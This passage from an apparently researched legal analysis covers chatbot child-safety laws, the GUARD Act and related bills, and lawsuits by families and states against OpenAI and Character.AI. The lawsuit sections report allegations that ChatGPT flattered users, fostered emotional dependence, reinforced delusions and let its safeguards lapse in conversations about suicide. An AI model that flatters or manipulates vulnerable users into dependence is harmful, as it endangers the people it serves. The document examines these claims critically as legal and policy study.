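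Washington lets individuals sue but, according to LexBlog, does not provide statutory damages, which are fixed sums a plaintiff can collect without proving the size of a loss. Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect on the same day, does provide them. Washington's provision is modeled on a health-privacy law that works through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which ordinarily compensates only injury to "business or property". A family whose child has died would probably still need an ordinary product-liability claim.

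In Colorado, where Juliana lived, a 2024 amendment to the state's privacy act put extra duties on platforms that know a user is under 18 or "willfully disregard" the fact. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report from Georgetown Law, examines how that standard could apply to Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok, including signals such as the age a user gives at sign-up and age data in a platform's network traffic. The ages that children state in their chats would fit this standard well. But the act is a privacy law that state officials enforce, so it doesn't give families damages or require a company to test how its chatbot treats children.

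The range of products these laws cover may matter as much as what they require. Washington's law exempts general virtual assistants, some gaming and business bots and narrow educational tools, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). A broad reading of "assistant" could exempt products that teenagers use for emotional support. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

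### The GUARD Act and the rest of Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). It would also make it a crime for companies to provide chatbots that solicit minors or promote suicide, with fines of up to $100,000, according to *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* by NCOSE, an anti-exploitation group that supports the bill. This would partly address Marquez-Garrett's complaint that criminal law is written as if only people could be predators.

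The bill would give families no new right to sue for compensation, although in many states a plaintiff can use a company's breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The US and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. It relies on age checks, bans and notices rather than safety testing.

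The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, is much closer to what Marquez-Garrett asked for. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law.

Parents who say chatbots harmed their children wrote to Senate committee leaders before the GUARD Act's committee vote, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. As of 29 June, the full Senate had not voted on it, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and nothing suggests that it has since. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

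The House also passed its own online child-safety package in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that in August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, setting up a conflict with a House package that several senators had called "toothless".

By November, senators were looking to the annual defence bill instead. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate version includes a measure by Hawley and Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. It is unclear whether the measure would cover a chatbot with no human abuser behind it.

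On 16 November the same two senators introduced a separate bill against arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arises, in cases where a minor was harmed online. Such agreements kept the Texas families out of court. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern, told a Senate panel that people can sue "in name only" if their cases are then sent to a private arbitrator.

### Objections and replies

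Critics of the GUARD Act first objected to its definitions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the original wording "imprecise and unconstitutionally overbroad" and predicted that companies facing large fines would shut minors out. The Chamber of Progress warned that the bill could block AI tutors and language-learning bots. The sponsors made a partial concession by narrowing the bill to systems that simulate emotional or personal relationships. EFF acknowledges that the change addresses some of the broadest concerns but still opposes the bill.

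Washington's law drew a similar complaint. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, asked for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. Legislators could write such requirements for some of Marquez-Garrett's own examples, such as the typing bubble, but "love bombing" would be much harder to define.

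The free-speech objection is stronger against the GUARD Act than it was against Garcia's lawsuit. Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and a ban on a whole type of conversation raises that question far more directly than a claim about a missing age check does. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. The GUARD Act's provisions on sexual content therefore look more likely to survive a court challenge than its general ban on companions. Hawley told Tulfo and Liu that AI companies "don't want to lose profit", which may well be true but doesn't address EFF's objection.

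Age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age to use the same service. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* says the bill would build a "surveillance regime" without making children much safer. But the alternative, asking users how old they are, has already failed at Character.AI. Under Australia's new codes, a companion service can either check ages or prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for anyone, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply. Blocking explicit material for everyone protects children from it without age checks, but it wouldn't address emotional dependence.

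The think tank ITIF argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that parental controls are better than bans because families differ. It gives qualified praise to the CHATBOT Act, a rival Senate bill from April 2026 built around such controls. The argument is somewhat persuasive for an older teenager who uses an AI companion harmlessly. It is less convincing for the children in these lawsuits, since Juliana's mother didn't know the app existed and Google's parental controls had not protected "T.S."

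## The lawsuits against OpenAI and the results in court, November 2025 to December 2026

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California state courts. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a general assistant that people use for homework, office work, programming and personal conversation.

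That makes a case against ChatGPT harder to win than one against Character.AI. A jury might see little value in an app for talking to imaginary companions, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and most of them presumably find it useful and come to no harm. The lawyers respond that certain features make ChatGPT behave like a companion. Marquez-Garrett and their co-counsel listed these features in a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026): a lasting memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour.

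Before these seven suits, Matthew and Maria Raine had filed a similar one against OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare that case but later left it to another firm, Edelson PC. Marquez-Garrett's firm does not represent the Raines.

Only one of the seven new suits concerns a child, Amaurie Lacey. Three others concern Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, adults who died by suicide. The remaining plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are adults who say ChatGPT caused or reinforced their delusions. In the six adult cases, the lawyers therefore can't rely on arguments about age checks or the immaturity of the teenage brain, and must argue that ChatGPT's design is dangerous for adults too.

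All seven suits, and the Raines' suit, blame GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for harm in or after April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that month because it made the model too flattering. The withdrawal is good evidence that the flattery was real and that OpenAI could reduce it.

The memorandum's claim that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" goes too far. Many of ChatGPT's 700 million users will develop a psychotic illness by coincidence, so a few lawsuits can't establish the cause. Hundreds of people have contacted Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). But people who call a lawyer about chatbots already believe that a chatbot was responsible.

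### The Lacey case

Amaurie Lacey died by suicide on 2 June 2025, aged 17. According to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his father, Cedric Lacey, alleges that ChatGPT formed an intense relationship with Amaurie over weeks and that Amaurie withdrew from other people and activities. The family says that the chatbot first offered Amaurie a crisis line but that its safeguards later failed.

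Lacey is suing for wrongful death, strict liability, negligence and unfair business practices. He wants damages and a court order changing how the company operates.

He also claims that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and proving this would help him prove negligence. That law requires intent, but nobody at OpenAI knew Amaurie or wanted him to die, and it is hard to see whose intention the court would examine. The ordinary negligence claim does not require intent.

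The lawyers call ChatGPT's memory a design defect because it keeps personal details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. They argue that a user then feels known, confides more and has less reason to turn to anyone else.

Memory is a better target for the lawsuits than most of the other features. Engineers added it on purpose, and users can switch it off, so OpenAI could have left it off for teenagers. It is also easier to separate from speech than a chatbot's tone, which would matter to a judge who followed Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between the design of an app and the ideas it conveys.

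California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI can readily point to benefits of ChatGPT's memory, which saves people from explaining their job or their allergies every time they open the app, but it would have a harder time defending the feature for a 17-year-old who is talking about suicide.

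The family first has to show causation. They need evidence that ChatGPT's memory of what Amaurie told it made him more dependent on it, and that this dependence contributed to his death. Memory could instead have protected him if OpenAI had used it to carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next.

The failed safeguards may be the stronger part of the case. If ChatGPT offered a crisis line, it had detected the danger and was capable of a safer response. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The company said so after Amaurie's death, so Lacey's lawyers would need internal documents to show that it knew earlier. If it did, the failure-to-warn claim would be simple, because OpenAI could easily have added a sentence telling users and parents about the problem.

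The family also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the company had compressed some of the model's safety tests into about a week, a schedule that employees resented and OpenAI defended. Those tests dealt mainly with catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, so a model could pass them and still be bad for a lonely teenager.

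### OpenAI's defences

When the seven suits were filed, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. That month it gave a fuller defence in the Raine case, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that its terms forbid minors to use the chatbot without a parent's consent, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

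The argument about misuse is weak. A maker generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or over a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The 100 referrals are more useful to OpenAI, since a jury might see them as reasonable care. The parents can reply that a system that detected danger 100 times should have done something other than continue the conversation. Adam's earlier troubles are probably the company's best argument, because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. The law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims against chatbot makers will likely depend on causation.

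OpenAI makes a related argument in cases about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which victims' families say ChatGPT helped the gunman. The company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker in a suicide case in which the user told the chatbot what he intended. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, and one victim's widow has replied that free speech does not protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

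Meanwhile OpenAI has changed ChatGPT. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards and more parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). As with Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, these changes help the families mainly as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Retiring GPT-4o, the model Lacey complains about, also gives OpenAI a reason to oppose his request for a court order.

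### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Marquez-Garrett argues that AI is a product like any other. When WIRED profiled them in 2026, their firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, summarised the argument in *Laura Marquez-Garrett Featured in WIRED*. It said that tools like ChatGPT are products, "not merely neutral platforms", and that their developers are responsible for defective design choices that contribute to serious harm.

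OpenAI disagrees and calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a court agrees with OpenAI, the families would lose their strict-liability claims and have to prove that the company was careless.

California courts have helped the plaintiffs less than the Florida ruling did. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because she found that a platform connecting its users was "more akin to a service than a product". Later that year, a federal judge in California asked whether each disputed function of social media platforms resembled a product, rather than classifying the platforms as a whole. That approach would suit Marquez-Garrett, whose memorandum already lists ChatGPT's features one by one.

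Judge Conway's ruling that Character.AI is a product, at least for claims about its design, does not bind a California judge. No appeals court has reviewed it, because Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an immediate appeal and the case then settled.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs may have technical difficulty proving that its design was defective. Plaintiffs in design cases usually point to the part that failed and describe a safer alternative. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. If that is right, an expert witness may be unable to trace a harmful reply to a particular engineering decision. This is a fairly strong objection to a claim about one bad sentence, but a much weaker one to a claim about memory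 or the lack of a cut-off for dangerous conversations, because engineers design such features in the ordinary way.

No court seems to have settled the question for ChatGPT. A week after filing the seven suits, Marquez-Garrett and their co-counsel asked for a single judge to manage them together with the Raine case. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, probably because their case was further along and they didn't want to wait for the others. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 and added four newer suits, for a total of twelve. He also paused the cases, including any argument over whether the complaints were legally sound, until a coordinating judge took over.

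Coordination lets the lawyers question each witness once and exchange evidence under one set of rules, but it doesn't merge the cases into one trial. The lawyers wrote in their memorandum that they expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts and to collect terabytes of records.

The proceeding was still growing in October 2026. Jain's group, now called Tech Justice Law, and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed four more on 14 October and expect these to join the others. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

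### The January settlement and the social media verdicts

No lawsuit over a chatbot's harm to its user appears to have reached a jury by early December 2026. The Character.AI cases were the oldest and might have reached one first, but in January Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlements bind only the people who signed them and leave no finding on whether the app was defective or caused a death. Agreeing to settle does not amount to an admission, because companies settle for many reasons, including to keep internal documents out of court.

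In March 2026 a father sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Google can't say in this case, as it did about Character.AI, that another company built the model.

The social media cases did reach juries. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their apps and failed to warn of the dangers. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million in all and held Meta responsible for most of it. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating that state's consumer-protection law by misleading the public about children's safety.

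These verdicts help the chatbot plaintiffs. The Los Angeles jury accepted that an app's design can be a substantial cause of psychological harm, even though Meta's lawyers blamed the woman's difficult home life. OpenAI will make similar arguments about its users, and its lawyers now know that a jury may reject them. The Lanier Law Firm, whose founder led the Los Angeles trial, also represents Zane Shamblin's parents.

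The verdicts carry less weight as law. A jury's decision does not bind any other court. The judge in Los Angeles had also thrown out the strict-liability claims years before the trial and let the case proceed on negligence, so the jury never decided whether Instagram or YouTube is a product. The plaintiff in that case had survived, while the parents of someone who died by suicide have to persuade a jury of what caused the suicide, which is harder than showing that an app made a person's life worse.

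Section 230 should be a smaller problem for the chatbot cases, since ChatGPT generates its own replies. But the more a case focuses on the words of a reply, the more it looks like a case about speech.

Jain told Fortune that releasing chatbots to minors is "like social media on steroids". She may be right about an individual vulnerable child, since a chatbot, unlike a feed, answers that child personally. Nobody has shown that chatbots are more harmful than social media for children in general, and the verdicts are not relevant, because neither jury heard evidence comparing the two.

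### The states' lawsuits

State governments have also filed suits. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, with Keller Postman (2026) as outside counsel. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and profit ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits in their own state courts. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

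Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share outside counsel and much of the same text. Iowa had asked in April for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave, a private firm, to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. Its request, *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), recommended a contingent fee, under which the lawyers are paid only if the state recovers money, and said the claims "have not been litigated to judgment in any court".

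Many of the allegations match Marquez-Garrett's. The states say that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, released models without enough testing, and gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that suggested it was safe for children. They also raise complaints that the families' suits do not emphasise, including bad tax advice and the collection of children's data. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

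The states' legal theory is easier to prove than the families'. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't, so they can rely on consumer-protection law and don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, since it doesn't protect false advertising. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told the ABA Journal that no regulatory framework covers emotional or psychological harm from AI tools, but that governments can use their consumer-protection powers against the companies. The states still have to identify statements that were misleading, and OpenAI can argue that a general promise of safety doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

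OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its product.

The states are following a method that state attorneys general used against Meta, which settled with them for $942 million in August 2026. The 2023 litigation against Meta involved 42 attorneys general from both parties, while only eight sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans. A similar settlement could change how ChatGPT treats minors across the country, but Cedric Lacey would still have to prove his own case to recover damages for his son's death.
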